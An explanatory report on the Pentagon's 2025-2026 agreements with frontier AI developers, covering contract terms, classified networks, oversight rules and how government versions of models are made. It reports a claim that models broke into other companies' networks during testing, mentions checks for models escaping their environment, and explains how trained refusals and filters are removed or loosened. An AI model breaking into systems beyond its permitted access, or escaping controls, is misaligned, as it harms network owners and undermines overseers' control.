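# Frontier AI Developers' Defense and Intelligence Contracts and the Oversight of the Models Made Under Them

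## What the contracts, the models and the oversight rules are

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2025, four American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) signed agreements to adapt their models for the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025). In the simplest case, a company takes a model it already sells to the public, changes it for military customers and installs it on a classified network. This raises the questions of whom the company must tell, outside itself and the military, and whose safety rules apply to the changed model.

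The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the awards. In its announcement of July 14, 2025, CDAO (2025) named all four companies and capped each award at $200 million. The awards would total $800 million only if the office exercised every option, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) found from contract papers that the government released after a lawsuit that the prototypes the companies agreed to build became the basis for AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

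Newer documents call the same office the Super Intelligence Office. It changed its name because a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its existing programs continue, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

### Models, weights and training

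An AI model of this kind takes in text or images as numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and produces an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model or train it further.

Developers find a model's weights by training it rather than writing them by hand. The model produces an output, and an algorithm measures how far it is from the right one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The first and largest stage is pre-training, in which a model goes through billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of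 millions of dollars.

Fine-tuning then continues the same kind of training on a smaller, chosen set of data, which changes the weights again. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of X-ray images, and a defense supplier might fine-tune one on military documents. Developers also use reinforcement learning at this stage, which rewards the outputs they want and penalizes the ones they don't.

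Answering a question, which engineers call inference, does not change a model's weights. An analyst can paste a secret report into a prompt and get a summary, and the weights stay the same. If the company fine-tunes the model on that report, the weights change and may carry traces of the report's contents. The two cases can look alike from outside, since in both "the model has worked with classified data", but only fine-tuning produces a different model. The ways to make a government version range from configuration alone to training from scratch, and they differ mostly in whether they change the weights.

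A model is also only one part of the product people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access, filters and other software. A company can change much of the system for a government customer, including its standing instructions, its filters and the documents it can search, without changing the model's weights.

### How to count training, and where "frontier" begins

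"Frontier" can be defined by a model's rank or by a fixed amount of training computation. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a catalog kept by a research group that tracks the industry, applies the term to models that ranked in the top ten by training computation when they were released, so the computation needed to qualify rises every year. Companies need a fixed number in law to check in advance whether a model qualifies. *California SB 53* (2025), a state statute on the developers of the largest models, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training.

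An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication or one addition. Researchers commonly estimate the total for a language model as

operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of word fragments in the training data),

because each fragment costs about two operations per weight on the way through the model and about four more when the algorithm works out the corrections. The formula assumes that the model uses all its weights on every fragment, which many current models do not. A model with one trillion weights that trains on 17 trillion fragments comes out at 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^26.

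That is a hundred trillion trillion operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need roughly 3,200 years. A hundred thousand such chips would need about twelve days if they never idled, but in real training runs they idle much of the time. When Epoch AI published *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* in May 2025, the first model it had estimated to be over the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released that February. The group projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its low scenario and about 80 in its high one. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, 10^25.

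Fine-tuning the trillion-weight model above on a billion word fragments takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the original run, but a run of that size can change a model's behavior in ways users notice immediately. How a rule counts fine-tuning therefore matters a good deal. Epoch AI's projection counts only new large training runs, not fine-tuned variants. California adds the computation for later fine-tuning to that of the original run, so when a developer fine-tunes its own model, the count starts from the original total.

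### Why models refuse

A refusal is a response in which a model declines to do what a user asks. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports a test in which the consumer version of ChatGPT was asked to help prioritize targets for drone strikes and replied that it could not provide that help.

Refusals come mainly from training and from filters. In training, developers reward a model for declining certain kinds of request until it does so routinely, and the behavior is then stored in the model's weights. A filter is separate software that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what its rules forbid. Most developers use both and also monitor the product after launch, expecting one layer to catch what another misses. A key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this layering "defence-in-depth".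 A company can switch off a filter, but to remove a trained refusal it usually has to fine-tune the model, which produces a new set of weights.

Military and intelligence customers have an obvious complaint about model refusals, because much of their lawful work looks like what a public product should decline. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists among the models' advantages that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". By the company's own account, they went through the same safety testing as its other models. A draft Pentagon contract document that The Intercept obtained went further, calling for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that language, and the Pentagon says it is in no active contract with the company.

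A low refusal rate is hard to interpret by itself. It can mean that a model no longer refuses to work with a document because of a secrecy marking, which removes a nuisance, or that it will help with things its makers once thought too dangerous. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase in the contract paper probably meant "little or no safeguards". That reading is possible, but it can't be checked without knowing the requests in question, which the paper does not describe.

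### Classified networks and Impact Levels

A classified network is one that the government keeps apart from the public internet and opens only to people with the right clearance. The Pentagon sorts the cloud services that hold its data by Impact Level, as defined in the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA)'s *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Impact Level 5 (IL5) is for sensitive unclassified data. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, works at this level (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). Its versions of ChatGPT and Grok have been open to about three million military and civilian workers since around the start of September 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). IL6, the highest level in the guide, is for data classified up to secret,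 and the provider must run it on equipment separate from everything else it operates. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes "IL7" as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

These levels grade data and the computers that hold it. The same weights could run at both IL5 and IL6, and very different models could run at the same level, so readers can't tell from a statement that a company's AI is "on IL6" whether anyone retrained it.

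### Three kinds of oversight

Civilian reporting laws require a developer to tell the public, or an agency outside the military, about its models, their risks or their accidents. Under California's law, for example, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

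Company safety policies are rules that a developer writes for itself. The main one is the safety framework, a published document setting out which severe dangers the company tests for, what results it would consider worrying and what safeguards it would then add. A separate usage policy lists what customers may not do with the product. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the company still decides the content and can revise it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

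Review also happens inside the national-security system, through security authorizations, military testing, inspectors general, and the committees of Congress whose members and staff can read classified material. ChatGPT joined the tools approved for unclassified military work only after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. DISA grants each cloud service its own provisional authorization, which it can revoke.

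A military model that is exempt from a state reporting law can still be subject to other checks. The exemption removes the company's duty to inform one audience. The promises in the company's own framework still apply, unless the framework has an exemption too, and the military can still refuse to allow the software on its network.

One check also cannot stand in for another. A cloud authorization depends on whether a service protects the data inside it, while a catastrophic-risk assessment under California's law considers dangers such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. Internal reviewers may see far more than any published report would contain, but outsiders often cannot tell what they looked at, or even who they are. After the CDAO changed its name, its website listed only two officials,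 and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm to Vincent who was running Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence.

### Making, releasing and using a model

Rules on AI can attach at three different moments, and public argument about the Pentagon's contracts often slides from one to another.

Rules on model development apply during training, before any customer has the model. In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run intended to pass the threshold, and a large developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights.

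Release rules apply when a model passes to someone else, but definitions of "deployment" vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a company's use of its own system as deployment. California law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excludes cases where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and covers internal use in other clauses. Delivering a model to a single military customer is not publication, and whether it counts as deployment depends on each law's wording.

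Rules on use govern what the customer does with the model afterwards. They include the company's usage policy and the military's own restrictions on software that could apply lethal force without human authorization, which Breaking Defense describes as severe but short of a complete ban. The best-known dispute in this field was also about use. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain applications in mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An outright win for either side would have settled what the military could do with the model, but not whether the company had to tell anyone how it trained the model.

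In May 2026, eight companies agreed to put their AI on classified IL6 and IL7 networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purpose as "lawful operational use". This phrase limits how military staff may use the models, but it could apply equally to an unmodified commercial model or to one that a company had retrained on secret files.

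## What the 2025 Pentagon agreements commit the companies to do

The May 2026 announcement about classified networks named the companies that had agreed to take part but gave very little detail about the work. The agreements that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in 2025 provide better evidence for those four companies. OpenAI signed in June, and the other three signed on July 14.

The Pentagon's notice of the OpenAI award, reproduced in HigherGov's federal contracts database (*HQ08832590012*), described the purpose as prototypes for national security problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the department's office work. OpenAI emphasized the office work and, according to DefenseScoop, spoke of transforming administrative operations, starting with how service members and their families get health care. A CDAO official told Breaking Defense (2025)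 that the project would go beyond the language models the Pentagon already had and "prototype agentic workflows", in which AI agents complete mundane tasks semi-autonomously. These descriptions can all fit one agreement because this kind of agreement lets the parties settle much of the work as they go.

### How a prototype agreement works

The legal form of the agreements is an "other transaction agreement", which American law defines as a transaction other than an ordinary procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. Section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code lets the Pentagon use this form for prototypes. Its main advantage is that it may attract companies unwilling to take on the paperwork of normal defense contracting.

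The process begins with a call for proposals. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as competed through a "program solicitation". The deal then has to qualify for the special treatment, usually because a "nontraditional defense contractor" does a significant part of the work. Such a contractor is a company that has not, in the past year, performed a defense contract under the full cost accounting standards, the government's detailed rules on how suppliers calculate their costs. A company of any size can qualify. HigherGov's entry classes OpenAI as a large business and still records significant nontraditional participation.

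The two sides then negotiate terms. Most of the clauses that the Federal Acquisition Regulation and the Pentagon's supplement to it supply for an ordinary purchase don't apply to a prototype agreement. OpenAI's agreement is exempt from the cost accounting standards and needs no subcontracting plan, and the law doesn't require the company to certify its cost data, as a normal contractor often must. The standard intellectual property clauses don't apply automatically either, so the parties negotiate who may use, copy or modify what. Those terms could determine whether the government ever holds an AI model's weights. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes Pentagon guidance on securing the rights to "use, maintain, repair, and upgrade AI systems" over their whole life. The guidance dates from August 2025, a month after the last of the four awards, so it could more easily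 have influenced the later amendments than the original terms.

The awards are for fixed amounts, which means the Pentagon pays a set price for agreed results, usually milestone by milestone, instead of reimbursing the company for its hours. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may award the company a production contract without holding another competition. The prospect of that contract may be worth much more to a company than the prototype money.

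Some outside checks still apply. An agreement worth more than $5 million must normally let the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examine the company's records, though companies are exempt if they have no other recent agreement that gives the government audit access. The Freedom of Information Act also applies, but for five years the Pentagon need not disclose a company's proposal or the technical information the company submitted in confidence.

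Most of the procurement rules that do not apply to prototype agreements concern price, accounting and fairness between bidders. Using a prototype agreement did not free OpenAI from a duty to report a training run to a civilian authority, because an ordinary procurement contract would not have imposed one. But outsiders need the document itself to know the terms, since they are mostly whatever the parties wrote rather than the standard clauses that anyone can look up for an ordinary contract.

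### The ceiling and the money committed

The $200 million figure is a ceiling. The government is bound only by its obligations, the money it has legally committed to a particular award. The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing. According to HigherGov, a contracts database, a later amendment added one dollar, bringing the total to $1,999,999, or about one percent of the ceiling. The database also shows that the agreement's end date moved from June 15, 2026 to June 15, 2027, which explains why later press reports described a two-year deal, although the Pentagon first expected the project to finish in about a year.

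Google's award looks the same. The notice in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) uses nearly identical language, with the same ceiling and the same $1,999,998 at signing. Google's agreement number directly follows OpenAI's.

Public databases are an unreliable record of what has happened since. The OpenAI entry was last changed on March 31, 2026, so it would not show any later payments, and money for classified work might be recorded elsewhere. The entry gives Las Vegas as the place of performance, but the Pentagon's notice says the work will be mainly in the Washington area. It also lists the agreement's maximum value as $1,999,999, so someone who found only that page would mistake one of the country's best-known AI contracts for a small research job.

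The known obligation of two million dollars is a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions that a leading system costs to develop from scratch, so it can't have paid for one. It could pay for a fair amount of fine-tuning. But meetings were a good part of what the companies promised, and if the company spent the money on those and on engineers' time, it paid for no fine-tuning.

### What the released papers contain

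The 2025 agreements commit all four companies to building prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in fields from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". These terms come from contract papers that The Intercept sued for under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has posted them on its website. In September 2026 Biddle described more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, covering the original agreements and some later amendments.

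All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision. Under it, the companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models, comment on its plans for adopting AI, and brief it on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. In return, they may receive briefings on military operations and threats, Pentagon plans for future AI adoption, and "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases".

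A benchmark is a set of test problems with known answers. A company can use a military benchmark to measure its model, or it can train the model until the score improves. The agreements allow for more than measurement, since one stated purpose of the operational briefings is to "inform development / release of technologies". The published wording does not limit that purpose to government products so, on a plain reading, a briefing on a military problem could influence what a company builds for everyone, subject to any secrecy rules that apply.

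The Pentagon also hoped that this exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models to address real-world challenges", and named intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as examples. The phrase appears in the papers of all four companies. It is the closest thing to a commitment to change the models themselves in the published parts of the original agreements, but it is vague. Refinement could mean fine-tuning on military data, or it could mean that officers report a weakness, such as poor map reading, and the company's engineers improve it slightly in the next commercial model.

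Other tasks look more like consulting. Engineers and policy experts from each company take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis, and the companies give presentations at technical meetings. According to Google's papers, the company leads seminars on "responsible AI" and briefs the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", in both classified and unclassified settings. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies the use of AI in war, told Biddle that this appeared to be the first time anyone had spelled out the extent of the collaboration "in explicit terms". She read the papers as showing engineers working in lockstep with the military on surveillance, targeting and killing. The published tasks bring the companies close to military planning, but those that are legible don't name a particular weapon or target list.

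Later versions of the agreements added items to the list of what the Pentagon was buying. The government redacted the descriptions of these items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. These redactions matter more than most because the descriptions are where a reader would expect to learn whether a company had promised a retrained model.

It is also unclear whether one of the released papers, a version of OpenAI's agreement labeled P00003, is the text that was signed. It contains the disputed wording about refusals. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate page, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, shows OpenAI agreeing to a version with that label. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the released text was the signed one, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said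 that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date. OpenAI says the text was a draft that it had rejected in part. Only OpenAI and the Pentagon are in a position to know, and either could settle the matter by releasing the signed version.

The disputed text lists as a deliverable the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", meaning models designed for national security uses. The same heading appears in the next version, which OpenAI signed on February 27 and whose status nobody has publicly challenged. The later agreement therefore almost certainly covers work on special models of some kind. But the government has redacted everything under that heading, so it is not publicly known whether "refinement" there means new training.

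### Asking companies to forecast their own risks

All four companies also agreed to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict what could go wrong with AI models that do not exist yet. According to the contracts, frontier companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of what is coming next, so they can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks of models due in the near term.

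Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute disputes the premise. She pointed out to Biddle that OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing, which casts doubt on their ability to build guardrails. She thinks their forecasts so far have little evidence behind them and tend to focus on dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She also considers it a conflict of interest for a company to report on the risks of its own products, and wants independent assessment instead.

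The contracts' reasoning has some merit. A company knows what it is training now and how the early versions behave, and an outside assessor generally learns this only if the company shares it. The Pentagon would know less if it refused to listen. But Khlaaf's objection applies once the forecast becomes the main evidence for a decision, because the company that writes it also sells the product and could lose the follow-on contract if the forecast is frank. The published parts of the agreements don't show anyone else checking the forecasts.

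The clause is also a kind of reporting duty, since each company must tell a military customer about the risks of its future models. That customer may keep the information secret, and state emergency offices and the public receive none of it under the clause.

### From prototypes to classified networks

Anthropic's models reached classified systems before those of OpenAI, Google and xAI, through Palantir rather than the July 2025 agreement. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Anthropic had arranged to build its models into the software of Palantir, a data analytics firm already approved for classified work. The Pentagon separately used Anthropic's technology to analyze imagery and other intelligence data under the $200 million pilot. The other three companies were also in the pilot, but in early March 2026 their models were not yet in use on classified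 systems. One company's model could therefore reach the military under two separate sets of agreements, and a description of one set may not cover the other.

The arrangement with Anthropic broke down over the move to put the pilot's products on classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up deal without the limits on use that it wanted, and the Pentagon then excluded it as a "supply chain risk". In the legal dispute over the exclusion, a district judge ruled for the company in August, but an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in September, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

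On February 27, OpenAI signed a deal that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed". The company said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it hoped the terms, as updated in March, would help open a path for other developers, and that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. The agreement permits the models only on cloud networks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which would rule out loading a copy onto a drone or another device that runs without a connection.

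The amendment commits OpenAI to placing engineers inside the military to help government staff install and use the system. They "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. Engineers working alongside users are likely to learn things about the model's behavior that never reach the company through a secure network. It is unclear from the released text what they may report to colleagues without clearances.

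The February 27 amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. It might give OpenAI a right to monitor its model, describe how the military supervises its own staff, or set out who fixes the software when it fails. Biddle notes that none of the released papers for Google or xAI contain such a section. This is too little evidence to conclude that those companies accepted less oversight, because when Biddle wrote, the government had produced the classified-network agreement only for OpenAI and still owed The Intercept the equivalents for the others. Google's later papers may well include such a section.

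On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. Oracle joined within hours. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalizing details. The announcements did not include payment amounts or dates when any model would be available. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, described the group as a mix of open-source suppliers, developers of proprietary models and infrastructure companies. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so the military could retrain one without the developer knowing.

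Two months later, in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had provided "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics" and that Congress and the public had received no meaningful information about the limits in the contracts or how the military was using the tools. Warren wrote as a critic, but the released papers largely support her complaint about the lack of detail. It took a lawsuit to get them, and the later deliverables are still blank.

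By September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work had already moved off Anthropic's models, and that the Maven command and intelligence platform had switched months earlier. He told reporters, including Vincent, that staff using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. He had every reason to praise the replacements, but his remarks establish that models from OpenAI and xAI were by then in working use on Maven, not just in prototypes and tabletop exercises.

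### GenAI.mil

Most military staff use these models on GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform. It opened on December 9, 2025 with only Google's Gemini, and by early July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of ChatGPT, were added on August 31.

OpenAI had started work on ChatGPT Mil in February and hoped to finish in early July. A former defense official told Tucker that preparing a frontier model for the platform is "arduous". Engineers have to find computing capacity, track users and their security conditions, gather the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask. While DISA builds the environment, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could enter it or the model could escape it.

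Most of that work concerns the environment around the model. A defense official described ChatGPT Mil as "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model", but was explaining why sensitive data has to stay in its own environment, and a separate copy of the same weights would fit that description. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* supports this reading. It reported that OpenAI was offering the military the same ChatGPT that other users get, with its standard guardrails, while Google and xAI had removed some model-level restrictions. If Semafor is right, the companies differ on whether they changed the model itself, which determines whether a government version is a new model, even though their products appear in the same menu.

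The platform is also more modest than the word "warfighting" suggests. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for planning, policy, logistics and administration. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) lists its core features as chat, files, projects and custom chatbots for repeated jobs such as travel forms. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Tucker that they don't want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. One official who pays for Claude at home complained to Vincent that 20 minutes of work with it gets as much done as four hours on government systems, partly because other software can't connect to the models on GenAI.mil.

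### Work for the intelligence agencies

The four agreements cover intelligence work, but they do not make every intelligence agency a customer. The NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps, belong to the Defense Department, but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) does not. A contract with "the Department" could therefore cover the first two unless its terms exclude them, while the CIA would need its own arrangement.

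OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote in March 2026 that the February agreement did not permit use by intelligence agencies and that such use would need "a follow-on modification", SiliconANGLE reported. Such modifications are routine, as this agreement's history shows, and the public might not hear of one for months. The exclusion also depends on who the user is. Analysts at a military command can do intelligence work without belonging to an intelligence agency, and Maven is partly an intelligence platform.

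Breaking Defense noted in May that the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model even though the administration was trying to ban the company from government work. Mythos had not yet been released publicly and is said to be strong at cyberwarfare. Nobody has said publicly which contract covers the NSA's use. A separate arrangement seems more likely than the July 2025 agreement, which was by then already affected by the dispute, but that is a guess.

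In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson found a separate $3.5 million agreement between OpenAI and Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare headquarters, which has at times shared its commander with the NSA. Poulson calls it OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. It is larger than the $1,999,999 on record for the company's $200 million award. Readers must create an account and log in to see the agreement in the government's database.

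The official announcements of the 2025 awards and Biddle's account of the released papers identify no contract between the CIA or the geospatial agency and any of the four companies. This is only weak evidence that no such contracts exist, because classified contracts don't appear in the public procurement database and the Freedom of Information Act lets the government withhold them.

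## How a government version of a model is made

The published parts of the 2025 agreements mention refining models for military problems, but they don't describe what the engineers would do. A company or an agency can make a government version of a model in five ways. The simplest requires no training. In the other four, someone trains a model on new data. Who trains it and whether the data is secret both matter, because reporting laws, company policies and secrecy rules apply to different steps.

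### The five training cases

| Case | What goes in | Who does the work | Where it runs | Do the weights change? | Who can inspect the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commercial model, only configured for government | The weights the public uses, plus new instructions, filters and searchable documents | The company, a cloud provider or a contractor | A government cloud, classified or not | No | Outsiders can test the public twin, but only the operator and the customer see the government settings |
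| 2. Company fine-tunes on unclassified data | Existing weights and chosen unclassified examples | The company | Training on the company's own or rented computers, use on a government cloud | Yes | The company fully, government testers by using it, outsiders not at all |
| 3. Company trains on classified data | Existing weights and classified material | The company, under government security rules | Training and use both in facilities cleared for secrets | Yes | The government and company staff with clearances |
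| 4. Government or another contractor retrains supplied weights | Weights that the developer handed over or published, and any data the new trainer chooses | The agency or contractor that has the weights | Wherever that agency or contractor decides | Yes | The agency or contractor, and the original developer only by permission |
| 5. Model trained from scratch for government | Random starting weights and a full set of training data | A company, the government or both | A very large data center, cleared for secrets if the data is classified | All of them are new | Depends on the contract and the secrecy of the data |

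Training here means that an algorithm uses examples to adjust a model's weights or add new ones. Engineers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that changes the model's answers. A model with an adapter behaves like a fine-tuned one, so it does not belong in case 1. A model given only longer standing instructions, a looser filter or a library of secret documents to search stays in case 1, however different the product feels to its users.

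A model moves from case 2 to case 3 if its training examples include even one classified document. But a company can improve its model considerably without using any. Officers can tell the company, in unclassified terms, that the model translates a certain dialect badly or refuses to process text with a secrecy marking. The company's engineers can then write fictional reports in the same format as real ones and train the model on those, which is still case 2.

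Cases 3 and 4 can involve the same data in the same building, but they differ in who runs the training. In case 3 the developer runs it, so it at least knows that a new model exists. In case 4 the developer may not know, because the training is run by someone else, who could be an agency, a defense contractor or, if anyone can download the model's weights, almost anyone.

A product can move from one case to another. A company might fine-tune a model on unclassified text and deliver it to an agency, which then trains its copy on secret files. The delivered model falls in case 2 and the agency's model in case 4. A law that covers the company's training run may not cover the agency's.

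Outsiders can examine the same weights that the military uses only in case 1. In that case, if a university researcher finds a dangerous weakness in the public model, the government copy probably has it too, unless a filter there catches it. Tests of the public model are much weaker evidence about a retrained government copy.

### Claude Gov

Anthropic's Claude Gov is the government version with the clearest public evidence of changed weights. The company's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon and other agencies, mentions a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks", so case 1 does not apply.

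According to the complaint, Anthropic built the models using feedback from national security agencies. It wanted them to handle classified information better, be more proficient in important foreign languages and analyze cybersecurity data in more depth. They are also less likely to refuse work on military operations or threat analysis. None of this requires secret training data. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported when covering a later Pentagon plan that companies' models had until then read classified data but not been trained on it. On that evidence, Claude Gov belongs in case 2, though The Decoder's account relies on an unnamed defense official and could have missed an exception.

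Some government users of Claude had the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, but the Pentagon started using Claude Gov only in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Earlier users presumably had the commercial model. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose work includes dangerous infections, was also using the commercial model in 2025, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to resolve the problem. The order does not describe the solution, which could have been a change of settings or a switch to another model.

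### What OpenAI, Google and xAI supply

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 for agencies to run in their own Microsoft cloud space. Neither that setup nor the name shows that OpenAI trained the model differently, so case 1 fits best. ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, probably fits case 1 too, since Semafor reported that the military was getting the same ChatGPT as other users. However, Vincent calls the models on that platform "government-tuned". An engineer would take "tuned" to mean fine-tuned, but a reporter might well use it for a product with military settings and its own cloud.

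It is harder to tell which case the "OpenAI Mission Models" named in the contract papers belong to. When OpenAI won its award, The American Bazaar (2025) reported that the company was offering custom models for national security on "a limited basis". In its statement on the February 2026 agreement, OpenAI said it was not supplying models with "guardrails off" or without safety training, and would not remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. A company could keep both promises and still fine-tune a model on military vocabulary. The words "custom" and "refinement" suggest case 2, but they don't show whether OpenAI changed any weights or what data it used.

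For Gemini for Government and Grok for Government, the evidence consists mostly of remarks about guardrails. Built In, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to lift all guardrails on their models for government users. Semafor reported that only Google and xAI removed some model-level restrictions. Semafor's account is more specific and fits OpenAI's own statement better, so "all" is probably too strong. People use "guardrail" to mean a filter, a contract term or a trained refusal, so Google and xAI could have switched off filters (case 1) or trained refusals away (case 2). Semafor's wording suggests training but doesn't establish it.

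OpenAI has also installed weights at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) lists the laboratory among the company's existing government clients. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that his company was the first to deploy models at the national laboratories. Case 4 starts from an installed copy, because a laboratory with the weights, powerful computers and the right staff could retrain the model. If the laboratory only runs the copy it received, the model is unchanged and remains in case 1.

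None of the known products was trained from scratch for government (case 5). Such a model would be expensive and would soon fall behind commercial models, which companies replace every few months.

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

P00003, the contract document of doubtful status that The Intercept obtained, describes OpenAI's mission models most directly. In a list of what OpenAI had to deliver, the document defines them as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates", but it gives no figure for "minimal". Biddle counts two released documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize refusals.

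After The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the Justice Department lawyer who had confirmed that the document was the signed version retracted that confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the Pentagon's technology chief, then blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing". He suggested that the document might be a draft, though he was unsure what it was, and promised a full account of how officials came to release it. He later stopped replying. The lawyer eventually promised the "correct document" but gave no date.

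OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such language and that the Pentagon removed it after OpenAI objected. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Bliss's denial is narrower than Evans's, because it would still be true if an earlier version of the contract had contained the phrase, or if the current one made the same demand in other words.

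The signed page of February 6 carries the same label, which is evidence against the explanation that the text was a draft. But negotiators can keep one label through several rounds of changes, so the signature may belong to a different version. A filing mistake is plausible, but it would be easier to accept if the Pentagon had released the other version. Coverage up to mid-September 2026 shows no sign that it had, and it is unclear whether it has since.

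OpenAI says the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse. The February 27 agreement lists work on mission models, but the description is fully redacted.

OpenAI published its assurance about guardrails the next day. The assurance doesn't strictly contradict the disputed definition, because a company could train a model to accept almost any ordinary military request and still refuse to help with a biological weapon. The correct document, if it appears, should show what OpenAI promised about refusals, but it might not show whether the engineers kept that promise by changing filters or by changing weights.

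### The plan to train on classified data

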